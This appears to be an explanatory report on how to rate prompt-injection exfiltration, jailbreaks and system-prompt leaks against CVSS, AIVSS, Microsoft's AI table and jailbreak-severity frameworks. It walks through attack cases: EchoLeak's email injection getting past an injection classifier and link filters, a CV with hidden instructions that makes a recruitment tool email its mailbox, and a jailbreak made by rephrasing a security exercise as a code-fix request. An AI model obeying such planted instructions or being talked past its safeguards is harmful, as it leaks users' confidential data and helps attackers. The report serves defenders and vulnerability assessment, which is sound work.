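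The CVE record, from GCVE (2025), includes both Microsoft's and NVD's vectors:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Anyone could send the email |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | The attack needed no rare conditions, but it had to get past several defences |
| Privileges Required | None | None | Only employees could use Copilot, but the attacker didn't need to |
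| User Interaction | None | None | The victim only asked Copilot a question |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | The flaw was in Copilot, and the data came from mail, files and chats |
| Confidentiality | High | High | The attacker could take anything in the model's input |
| Integrity | Low | None | The attacker could influence Copilot's reply |
| Availability | None | None | Copilot kept working |
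| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** | |

Microsoft's AI table leaves the recruitment tool's case unclear, but the EchoLeak score helps. Microsoft rated User Interaction as None for EchoLeak because it decided that asking an ordinary question didn't count as interaction. Under CVSS 4.0, User Interaction would probably be rated Passive, which would lower the score.

A scorer using CVSS 4.0 could also reasonably rate Attack Complexity High, because the attack had to get past a classifier that looks for injections, a filter that removes outside links, and a rule limiting where the page may load images from.

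### Why Microsoft and NVD disagree

The two vectors differ only in Scope and Integrity. Starting from NVD's 7.5, changing Scope alone gives 8.6, and changing Integrity alone gives 8.2. The score becomes critical only with both changes.

In CVSS 3.1, Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. Microsoft presumably treated Copilot as one component and the mailbox and file stores as others. NVD's choice makes sense if Microsoft 365 is a single service where Copilot reads documents with the employee's own access rights. Ravia's term for the attack, "LLM scope violation", refers to untrusted text that makes a model use trusted data, not to the CVSS metric.

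There is a smaller disagreement about integrity, where a rating of Low seems about right. The attacker could make Copilot leave the malicious email out of its list of sources, which alters the answer that the employee sees. Ravia claims "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, but the published attack only read data and didn't change any stored document.

NVD's reading limits the score. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that only exposes data and stays within one scope can't score above 7.5, even if the data is every email in a company. The formula adds at most 3.9 points for ease of attack and 3.6 for a total loss of confidentiality. Under version 4.0, the same kind of theft with no user interaction scores 8.7 if the damage stays inside the application, and 9.2 if another system also suffers a high loss of confidentiality. The score still depends mainly on whether the mailbox counts as part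 of the assistant.

Microsoft has not always scored such leaks the same way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another information leak in Copilot, from October 2025, with a score of 9.3 and the same vector that Microsoft gave EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a leak from June 2026 with a score of 7.5 and the base vector that NVD gave EchoLeak, yet Microsoft rates its severity as Critical. Differences between the flaws may justify the different scores, but little public information exists about the 2026 one. STAR Labs describes its cause as missing authentication, while Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes command injection and says that customers don't need to do anything.

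Anyone who looks only at CVSS scores of 9.0 or more would therefore miss a leak that Microsoft considers critical. A third Copilot leak required user interaction, in the form of one click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives its score as 7.1 and Microsoft's level as Important. Without the interaction, the same vector would score 8.2.

CISA's assessment of EchoLeak is more severe than NVD's score suggests. CISA rates the technical impact as total, as it did for the two coding flaws that let an attacker run commands, but it also says that an attacker could automate the EchoLeak attack. Under CISA's 2026 order on repair deadlines, a flaw is more urgent if attacks on it can be automated, so by that measure EchoLeak was worse than the coding flaws.

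*EchoLeak* (2025) notes that no real attacks are known to have used the EchoLeak vulnerability, and Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of its logs.

### What counts as proof

A model's statement that it ran a command does not prove that it did. The model produces likely text, and the likely text after a command is something that looks like its output, so it can write a convincing list of files on a computer it has never had access to. A password in a reply may also be made up, or be a common example from programming manuals.

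Evidence of code execution has to come from the machine. A process log can show the command, the time and the account that ran it. A new file with a name the tester chose beforehand is also good evidence, as is a request from the machine to the tester's server. Rehberger made the calculator open on the developer's screen, which is harmless and hard to fake. He also connected the machine to a remote control server, which showed that an attacker could keep control of it.

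The evidence also has to show where the code ran. A log entry from the product's own code-execution sandbox shows only that a feature works. A tester can record the machine's name, the account and the network addresses the code could reach, and ask the application's owner to confirm that these lie outside the sandbox.

The best evidence of data exfiltration is a request that arrives at the tester's server and contains a planted marker. The marker is a random string that the tester puts into a private document in a test account before the attack. A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 18 quintillion possible values, so the model can't produce it by chance, and its arrival shows that the data left the system.

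A request without a marker is weaker evidence. It shows that something contacted the server but not that private data left the application, because email scanners and link previews also open addresses automatically. Requests can also arrive late, and using a new marker for each attempt shows which attempt caused each one. Separate markers also make a reproduction count such as 7 of 10 easy to check, because nobody needs a language model to judge the replies.

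Sometimes a tester can't plant a test secret, for example when the model seems to reveal a key from the developer's system prompt. The tester can instead repeat the question in several fresh sessions. If the same long, random-looking key comes back every time, the model is probably copying it, though the key could still be a well-known example from its training data. The owner can settle this by comparing the key with the real one. A tester shouldn't try logging in with the key without the owner's permission.

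Microsoft applies a similar standard to attacks that infer a model's training data. In its table for AI systems, it counts such a finding only if an attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result. A reply that looks like a customer's medical record is not enough, since the model may have made it up.

A missing log entry doesn't prove that an attack failed. In the ShadowLeak attack, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not appear in the logs of the victim's browser and computer. Testers who check only those logs could wrongly record the attack as failed. They need the receiving server's log, and the application's owner needs logs from the company that runs the agent.

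### Criteria for each severity band

The table below combines Microsoft's rules for Windows, online services and AI systems with the CVSS metrics. No standards body has published it in this form. Microsoft's "important" appears as high and its "moderate" as medium. The published rules give little guidance on code that runs inside an AI application's sandbox, so the lower rows for code execution depend more on judgement.

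Ordinary use of the application, such as asking it a question, doesn't count as user interaction here, just as it didn't when Microsoft scored EchoLeak. If a tester has demonstrated several versions of an attack, the worst one determines the band. A finding without the kind of proof described above doesn't belong in any band yet.

| Band | Code execution | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider's text runs commands on another person's machine, outside any sandbox, and nobody has to approve them. Or the code escapes from a virtual machine to its host, or reaches another customer's systems without a login. | An outsider obtains another person's confidential data and can choose what to take, without a click. Or sensitive data from one customer reaches another. |
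| High | The same effect on another person's machine, but the victim has to approve a request or take unusual steps, or the attacker needs an account. | The same theft, but the victim has to click at least once. Or a user obtains confidential data meant for more privileged people in the same organisation. |
| Medium | The code stays in a sandbox but can reach limited data or services that the attacker shouldn't have. | Internal data that isn't sensitive leaks. Or the attacker gets fragments of private data, can't choose them, and the loss does no serious harm. |
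| Low | The code stays in a sandbox and reveals only minor technical details about it. | Harmless details leak that the owner didn't mean to publish. |
| Informational | The code runs in a sandbox that the product provides for this purpose and reaches only the attacker's own session. | The attacker obtains only their own data or data that is already public. |

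## Is getting past a filter a vulnerability, and how severe is it?

Whether a filter bypass counts as a vulnerability depends mostly on what the filter is there to prevent. Getting a shopping assistant to swear harms hardly anyone, but the same trick of wording might get a model to write attack software that no public tool can match, which is far more serious. AI companies disagree about which bypasses they want researchers to report. In 2026 Anthropic, and later an industry group, published draft scales for rating bypasses.

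### Which reports companies accept

Microsoft's table for AI systems treats changed output as a content issue and excludes replies that only the attacker sees. That works well for the swearing assistant but less well for dangerous knowledge, because malware from a chatbot can harm other people even if only the attacker sees the reply. Microsoft's threat researchers use a definition that allows for this harm. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that they define a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards should have prevented.

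OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which rewards outside researchers for reporting safety problems even if these aren't conventional security flaws. The programme covers text that hijacks another person's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. For example, OpenAI doesn't want reports of a model using rude language or returning information that is easy to find with a search engine. It runs private campaigns on some dangerous subjects, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which researchers apply to join. It may also pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

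Anthropic, by contrast, asks for jailbreaks, but only cyber ones. Since July, researchers have been able to report possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive vulnerability reports. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso calls this a big change because ChatGPT's bounty still excludes jailbreaks. He argues that a jailbreak gives an attacker new abilities simply through access to a vulnerable model.

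The bounty programme 0DIN also accepts jailbreaks if the output passes a test. The anthrax test in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* requires a reply to score at least 70% on a weighted check for weaponization content.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that AI companies must give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks, because the companies can't find every jailbreak themselves. One of its authors searches for jailbreaks professionally and so has a stake in this, but the argument is still sound. Even a company that doesn't pay for jailbreaks may need an address where people can report them.

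### Why a bypass is an awkward kind of bug

A bounty programme works best when each report leads to a repair. Jailbreaks fit badly with OpenAI's condition that a flaw have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", because blocking one wording leaves many others. According to Resilient Cyber, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a mathematical proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

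The proof shows that a bypass always exists, but not how hard one is to find, which varies a great deal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how quickly the difficulty changed. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defence that had survived about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method that improves an attack using only the model's responses. By April, the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A report that finding a jailbreak now takes little effort is therefore useful to a developer, even if nobody can remove the underlying weakness.

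A filter may also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic sorts cyber requests for Fable 5 into four groups:

- It prohibits help with things such as ransomware and malware, which benefit attackers far more than defenders.
- It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits, until it can better check who is asking.
- It allows some low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction of it.
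- It means to allow benign work such as debugging and log analysis, and expects to block some of it by mistake.

Anthropic calls the extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It affected Resilient Cyber's author when he asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and the service switched him to an older model. If he had reworded the question and got an answer, he would have bypassed a safeguard without gaining anything dangerous. A tester who reports only that a request got past the filter has not yet shown any harm.

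### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over one bypass took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic released it in June 2026 as a restricted version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CNAS reports that US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon's researchers had only rephrased a security exercise as a request to fix code.

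On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. CNAS describes the controls as the first use of such powers against an AI model.

The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, while Anthropic called it potentially "narrow" and "non-universal" and said the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic then tested other models, and according to Resilient Cyber, several less capable ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploits.

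Anthropic ran those tests itself and had good reason to want that result. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, gave the finding some outside support after reading the White House's report on the jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability to answer them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had given her the report, though she said the company wasn't paying her.

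Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that CAISI checked. This is good evidence that the classifier blocks that technique, but not that it would block a reworded version.

### How Anthropic's draft scale works

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded from the episode that the industry had no consistent way to judge a jailbreak. In early July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos-class models to repair software. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and a scorer rates each technique on four axes.

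| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Output that existing tools or weaker models also provide |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | Many unrelated tasks | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
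| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to get from knowing the technique to a working attack | One prompt, or success within a try or two | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps, which scores 0 |

Two of these axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know how to hack, and ease of weaponization depends on how well the user has to understand language models. A jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, it could take great prompting skill to use but produce work that impresses professional hackers.

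Output quality also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws in a program and only two are real, an attacker needs an expert to pick out the two. The model was supposed to replace that expertise, so the score falls.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Score capability gain, where the highest score is 4. If it is zero, stop and rate the finding CJS-0.
2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add all four scores.
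3. Convert the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. Decide whether the level understates the danger. Judgement can raise it but can't lower it.

Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level. A single output may be severe enough by itself, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may have no fix in the near future. It may also combine with other open findings into something materially worse.

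Without the stopping rule, the sum would give a useless jailbreak points for being easy to use and widely known. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, so that each is several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores fits that idea. If each extra point tripled the danger, for example, two extra points would multiply it by nine. But Anthropic doesn't claim that precision, and describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit".

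Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The severity of the Amazon bypass depends heavily on capability gain. The technique, a plain request to fix code, is easy to discover and about as easy to use as a technique can be. Both facts raise the severity level if attackers gained something new, as the government claimed, but if weaker models did the same work, as Anthropic says, the finding is CJS-0 regardless. Using the scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but both sides could have seen from it which test to run.

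### When the same output gets a different level

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the level would be CJS-0.

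The baseline can also change within months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 test runs. Mythos did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, built none on the same test. Once Anthropic had removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, it refused only 6% of harmful requests. A jailbreak that extracted similar exploits from Fable 5 would have helped attackers a lot before GLM-5.3 came out and much less afterwards, although running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power.

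A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall because attackers have better tools elsewhere, even though nobody is safer. That makes CJS a poor guide to the overall danger from AI-assisted hacking. It is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw or restrict one particular model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can switch to another.

Attackers can often switch models cheaply. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the press release for the cost estimates described earlier, reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and notes that an attacker refused by one model can try another. If jailbroken competing models count as existing tools, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of another company's jailbreaks.

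0DIN's score, from 0 to 10, rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects, the range of subjects, and the danger of the output. A trick that works on every chatbot would score well on this scale, but it might score zero on Anthropic's if the weakest of those chatbots already supplies the same help.

A tester who claims a capability gain therefore has to try the same task on other public models and tools, and record which ones and when. Ten attempts on each may be too few to tell them apart. For example, Fable 5 might succeed in 9 of 10 attempts and a weaker model in 5 of 10. If the two were equally capable, chance alone would still produce a gap that large in Fable 5's favour about 7% of the time. Even if the gap is real, it may matter little, because an attacker whose model succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The stronger model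 then mainly saves time, unless the attacker can't tell a good result from a bad one.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but does not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

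A scorer rates a jailbreak technique from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model with no safeguards. A capability scope of 3 means that the technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

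The Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. In Anthropic's draft, only a gain of zero blocks the other scores, so a jailbreak with a small gain can still get a higher rating by being broad, easy and public. The Forum's ceiling seems to limit that increase, which is probably an improvement because there are many well-known techniques that are only slightly useful.

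The Forum also gives an example of a jailbreak with zero gain. A jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic, but black-market sites already sell that service. The company should still deal with the flaw through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's draft. The three schemes overlap a good deal.

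| What the axis covers | Anthropic's CJS | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
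| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

A jailbreak's depth describes whether it works for only one reply or for a whole conversation or long agent task. Depth matters because agents now carry out attacks in many steps. According to CNAS, Fable 5's model card reports that the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single replies within hours and needed days to extend it to longer agent tasks.

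### What the jailbroken system can reach

Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic's axes leave out what the jailbroken system can access. A jailbreak would score the same on a customer-service chatbot as on an agent that controls a company's production systems, although these are very different events.

The objection is correct, but it concerns a kind of harm that CJS doesn't measure. CJS rates how much a model helps an attacker hack other systems. If the model writes an exploit, it matters little whether the model has tools, because the attacker can run the exploit. CVSS or AIVSS is better suited to rating an attack on the application itself.

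The hidden instruction in a CV that makes the recruitment tool email its mailbox to an applicant is rated CJS-0, because the attacker gains no hacking capability. The same finding scores 7.1 (high) under CVSS 4.0. A company that used CJS for all its AI findings would therefore file a stolen mailbox as informational. Using only CVSS can cause the opposite mistake. A jailbreak that extracts a new kind of exploit from a public chatbot may not harm the chatbot, its data or its other users, so there is almost no impact to score under CVSS.

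If a bypass is only a step towards theft or running a command on someone's machine, a tester should rate the final effect. The EchoLeak attack had to get past a classifier meant to detect prompt injections, but Microsoft and NVD scored the loss of data.

### Who decides the level

Anthropic's rule against lowering a level only partly addresses Resilient Cyber's concern about companies rating themselves, because it applies only after scoring. The company still chooses the capability-gain score, and a score of zero ends the process. That zero may also be based on the company's own tests, as it was for Fable 5.

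The Forum's framework moves ownership from one company to a group of them, which should make it harder for a single developer to bend the rules for its own model, but it doesn't make the raters independent. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, run it against models from across the industry and assess its severity. That would cover the disputed step, the comparison with other models. But in June the government acted before anyone had settled how serious the bypass was, so official ownership doesn't guarantee a careful rating either. Whoever owns the framework, publishing the list of tools and models behind each capability-gain score would help, because others could then repeat the comparison.

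### When a revealed system prompt matters

Getting a chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions is one of the most familiar bypasses, and Microsoft and Anthropic both don't treat it as a security problem. Anthropic says such techniques are not cybersecurity risks, that it doesn't intend to prevent them, and that it publishes its system prompts anyway.

OWASP's 2026 list includes system prompt leakage in a wider category. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that the category used to be called System Prompt Leakage and now also covers developer instructions, retrieved documents and descriptions of the model's tools. The severity ranges from informational, if the exposed text contains no secrets or security rules, to critical. A leak is critical if an attacker can use it to take a lot of data or gain higher privileges, either because the text contains passwords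 or because the application relies on its secrecy to control access.

SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose prompt includes the code for its best customers and the name of the agent who serves them. An attacker who reads the prompt can pose as one of those customers. In another case, the attacker steals a key to an outside service from a tool description. In a third, the attacker learns only the tools' names and parameters, which reveals no secret but gives the attacker targets for later injections.

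Nobody claims that the wording of a prompt is valuable, and OWASP, Microsoft and Anthropic agree when the prompt is harmless. They differ over prompts that contain something that shouldn't be there. Anthropic can publish its prompts because it presumably keeps secrets out of them, but a small company that built a chatbot in a hurry may not have done so. OWASP's approach is more useful to that company because it leads the company to keep secrets out of the prompt, as MITRE recommends, and to check customers' status in ordinary code.

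The bands below apply these ideas to both kinds of finding. The top and bottom rows closely follow the published examples, but the middle rows are a matter of judgement. A bypass that leads to data theft or code execution is rated under the criteria for those effects instead.

| Band | Jailbreak that helps with hacking | Disclosure of hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A public technique works across many kinds of attack and gives even experts abilities that other available tools lack. | The text contains working credentials, or its secrecy controls access, and an attacker can use it to reach large amounts of data or gain higher privileges. |
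| High | The technique gives experts a real advantage, but it is narrow or hard to find. | The text contains credentials that open a limited part of another person's or the company's confidential data. |
| Medium | The technique helps beginners do what they would otherwise have to learn, but saves experts little time. | The text reveals rules that let a user obtain a service meant for others, without exposing sensitive data. |
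| Low | The technique slightly speeds up work that the attacker could already do. | The text reveals tool names and parameters that would help with a later attack. |
| Informational | Existing tools, other models or a search engine provide the same help. | The text contains only instructions about tone, format or subject. |

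## Should an attack that works only sometimes be rated lower?

An attack that works only sometimes usually shouldn't be rated much lower. A low reproduction rate protects a victim only if the attacker gets few chances or faces a penalty for each failure. Many attackers face neither limit. For example, a job applicant can send one poisoned CV to a thousand firms and lose nothing where it fails. OpenAI sets a minimum reproduction rate for its bounty, while FIRST lets an unreliable attack score somewhat lower under CVSS. A tester can also report the rate separately from the severity band.

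### Minimum rates in bounty programmes

OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". For other harmful actions by its agents, it sets no minimum rate but requires the report to show "plausible and material harm". Reliability also affects the reward. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues.

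OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 50%, but the rule saves its staff a lot of work. An attack that works half the time will almost always succeed at least once in five attempts. Staff would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 10% of the time, and 299 for one that works 1% of the time. Checking a fix for a less reliable attack also takes longer, for the same reason.

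Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the difficulty of working without a fixed minimum. Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. They then can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred times. Still, about one in six of the 140 or more AI reports that Google had received led its product teams to make changes, a rate similar to that of its wider programme. This suggests that AI reports are harder to check but not less useful, although Google excluded jailbreaks, and including them might have lowered the figure.

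Other companies ask for reproducibility without giving a number. As of December 2024, Microsoft's Copilot bounty required clear steps that its engineers could follow and a flaw that they could reproduce on the latest patched version. In its criteria for AI products, Google (2023) accepted attacks that make a security control misclassify something if the attacker could "reliably trigger" the error. Anthropic invited reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 without mentioning a minimum rate. An injection that steals a mailbox in 1 of 10 attempts is clearly outside OpenAI's terms, but at the other companies the decision would depend on who reads the report.

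### Testing for 50% with ten attempts

Ten attempts are too few to tell reliably whether an attack works at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will often get 5 successes in 10 attempts by luck, and one with a true rate of 60% will get fewer than 5 about 17% of the time. If the true rate is exactly 50%, a reporter might honestly submit 5 of 10, but an OpenAI employee who repeats the test will get 4 or fewer about 38% of the time.

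With 20 attempts, an attack that works 40% of the time still meets the 50% threshold in about 24% of tests, and one that works 60% of the time misses it in about 13%. To put the whole Wilson interval above 50%, a reporter needs at least 9 successes in 10 attempts, 15 in 20 or 60 in 100. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. The simplest reading is that at least half of them must succeed, so a reporter close to the threshold should make more than ten attempts and submit all of them.

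The result also depends on what the attacker does in one attempt. If a malicious email hijacks an agent 25% of the time, an attacker who plants three such emails has about a 58% chance that at least one works, provided the agent deals with each separately. The set of three passes OpenAI's test while a single email fails it, although the weakness is the same. Testing all three together is fair because a real attacker could also send three emails, but the report has to describe the attack that way.

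### How the severity scales treat unreliable attacks

FIRST states that the Attack Complexity metric in CVSS 4.0 "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attack takes. Confusingly, FIRST also says that Low complexity means the attacker can expect repeatable success, which an attacker with a 10% success rate can't. But High complexity requires a defence to evade, so an attack on an application without one can only be rated Low complexity.

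Attack Requirements fits better. FIRST rates it Present when success depends on specific conditions in the running system, such as a race condition, and notes that the attacker may have to launch such an attack several times against one target. The attacker doesn't fully control those conditions or a model's random choice of tokens. Present seems the better rating for an attack that works in 1 of 10 attempts, because FIRST describes None as meaning that the exploit works in "all or most instances". The case for None is that "instances" could mean installations instead of attempts, and that random choice is normal for a language model and so isn't a specific condition.

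CVSS 3.1 has no Attack Requirements metric, so scorers put race conditions under Attack Complexity. A NIST comparison of its ratings with those of other scorers shows that it changed one flaw's complexity from Low to High because its analysts identified a race condition. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 08/13/2025* (2025) records a change from High to Low for a flaw in which the analysts found no race condition, no secret specific to the target, and no need for the attacker to sit between two communicating computers. An unreliable prompt injection usually involves none of these, so NIST would probably rate its attack complexity Low.

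The effect of a Present rating depends on the rest of the vector. The CV injection falls from 7.1 (high) to 6.0 (medium). If the tool reads every CV automatically, the score falls from 8.7 to 8.2 and stays high. For a flaw that gives an outsider complete control of a system without any user interaction, the score falls only from 9.3 to 9.2. A race condition in OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote servers, might allow such an attack, and the security company Checkmarx lists its Attack Requirements as Present. CVSS 4.0 therefore gives an unreliable takeover of a server almost the same score as a reliable one.

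The reason the attempts fail also matters. If a classifier catches the CV injection nine times out of ten, Attack Complexity is High because the attacker has to get past a defence. The score is again 6.0, and it stays 6.0 if the tester also rates Attack Requirements as Present.

In AIVSS, unpredictability raises the score. OWASP argues that assessments of agents should shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the AIVSS formula has no term for the probability that an attack works. It does have a non-determinism factor, which measures how much an agent's behaviour varies for identical inputs. Raising this factor from 0 to 1 increases the recruitment tool's score from 8.2 to 8.5. That is reasonable as a description of the agent, because an unpredictable agent is harder to control.

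The non-determinism factor works badly if a scorer uses it to describe the attack, as OWASP seems to do in one of its examples. An employee poisons the documents that a public-relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks company data. OWASP sets non-determinism at 0.5, noting that the agent's behaviour varies somewhat but the injection is reliable. Setting it at 1 would raise the score from 8.9 (high) to 9.1 (critical), so by this reasoning a less reliable attack would be more severe.

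For jailbreaks, Anthropic's draft scale lowers the score for ease of weaponization if a technique needs many retries. But Anthropic defines ease by human effort, and a script can repeat a prompt a hundred times with almost none. A refusal is obvious, but retries take real effort when the attacker can't recognise a failure, such as a faulty exploit that may look correct until an expert tests it.

### One finding at three reproduction counts

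The table applies these rules to the CV injection, in which the recruiter asks an ordinary question and the tool emails the contents of its mailbox to an applicant. The impact is the same in every column. OpenAI's rule covers only its own products, so its row shows the result if another company adopted the rule. The AIVSS scores assume the factor values given earlier and no defences.

| Rule | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
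|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 50% minimum | Not accepted | Just accepted | Accepted |
| CVSS 4.0 | 6.0, medium | 6.0 or 7.1, depending on the scorer | 7.1, high |
| AIVSS | 7.9, high | 7.9 or 8.5, high | 8.5, high |
| Anthropic's CJS | CJS-0 | CJS-0 | CJS-0 |
| Microsoft's AI table, if a question isn't interaction | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Impact band with a separate count | Critical, 1 of 10 | Critical, 5 of 10 | Critical, 10 of 10 |

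CJS gives the lowest level throughout because the applicant gains no hacking ability. Microsoft bases severity on security impact, so its table has no column for reliability. Its security team may still consider ease of exploitation, but hasn't published a rule for how much this changes the rating.

If the theft works in 1 of 10 attempts, it could be judged anything from ineligible for a reward to critical. Most of that range comes from differences between the scales, because within any one scale the reproduction count changes the rating by at most one band.

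### When the attacker can keep trying

The case against lowering the rating is strongest when an attacker can retry easily and nobody notices the failures. An injection that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty.

The attacker may not have to make those attempts personally. A CV stays on file, and the tool may read it again whenever a recruiter compares candidates. Twenty comparisons then give the applicant twenty attempts from one upload. The repeats help only if success doesn't depend on a fixed condition, such as the contents of the mailbox.

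An attacker can also spread the attempts across many victims. If an applicant sends the same CV to 1,000 firms that use the tool, a 10% success rate yields about 100 mailboxes and a 1% rate about ten. A fully reliable attack would reach all 1,000, so the rate matters. But the theft of 100 mailboxes is still a serious incident, and the attack's failures elsewhere don't reduce the harm to the affected firms.

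A low reproduction count may also mean that the attack was poorly worded. In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, better-written attacks worked far more often. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability, so a low count from a first attempt at the wording is a poor reason to lower the score.

### When failures cost the attacker something

A low rate is better protection if a failed attempt can raise an alarm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who then stops the attack. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is:

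p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that a failure raises the alarm | Attack works 10% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 36% | 83% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

With almost no detection, the two attacks are about equally dangerous. When every failure alerts the defender, the attacker gets one attempt, and the less reliable attack is one-fifth as likely to succeed. The recruitment tool could move from the top row towards the bottom one if it showed recruiters any instructions it found in a CV and the firm then blocked the applicant. Limiting the number of applications would also help, though an applicant could get round the limit by using several email addresses.

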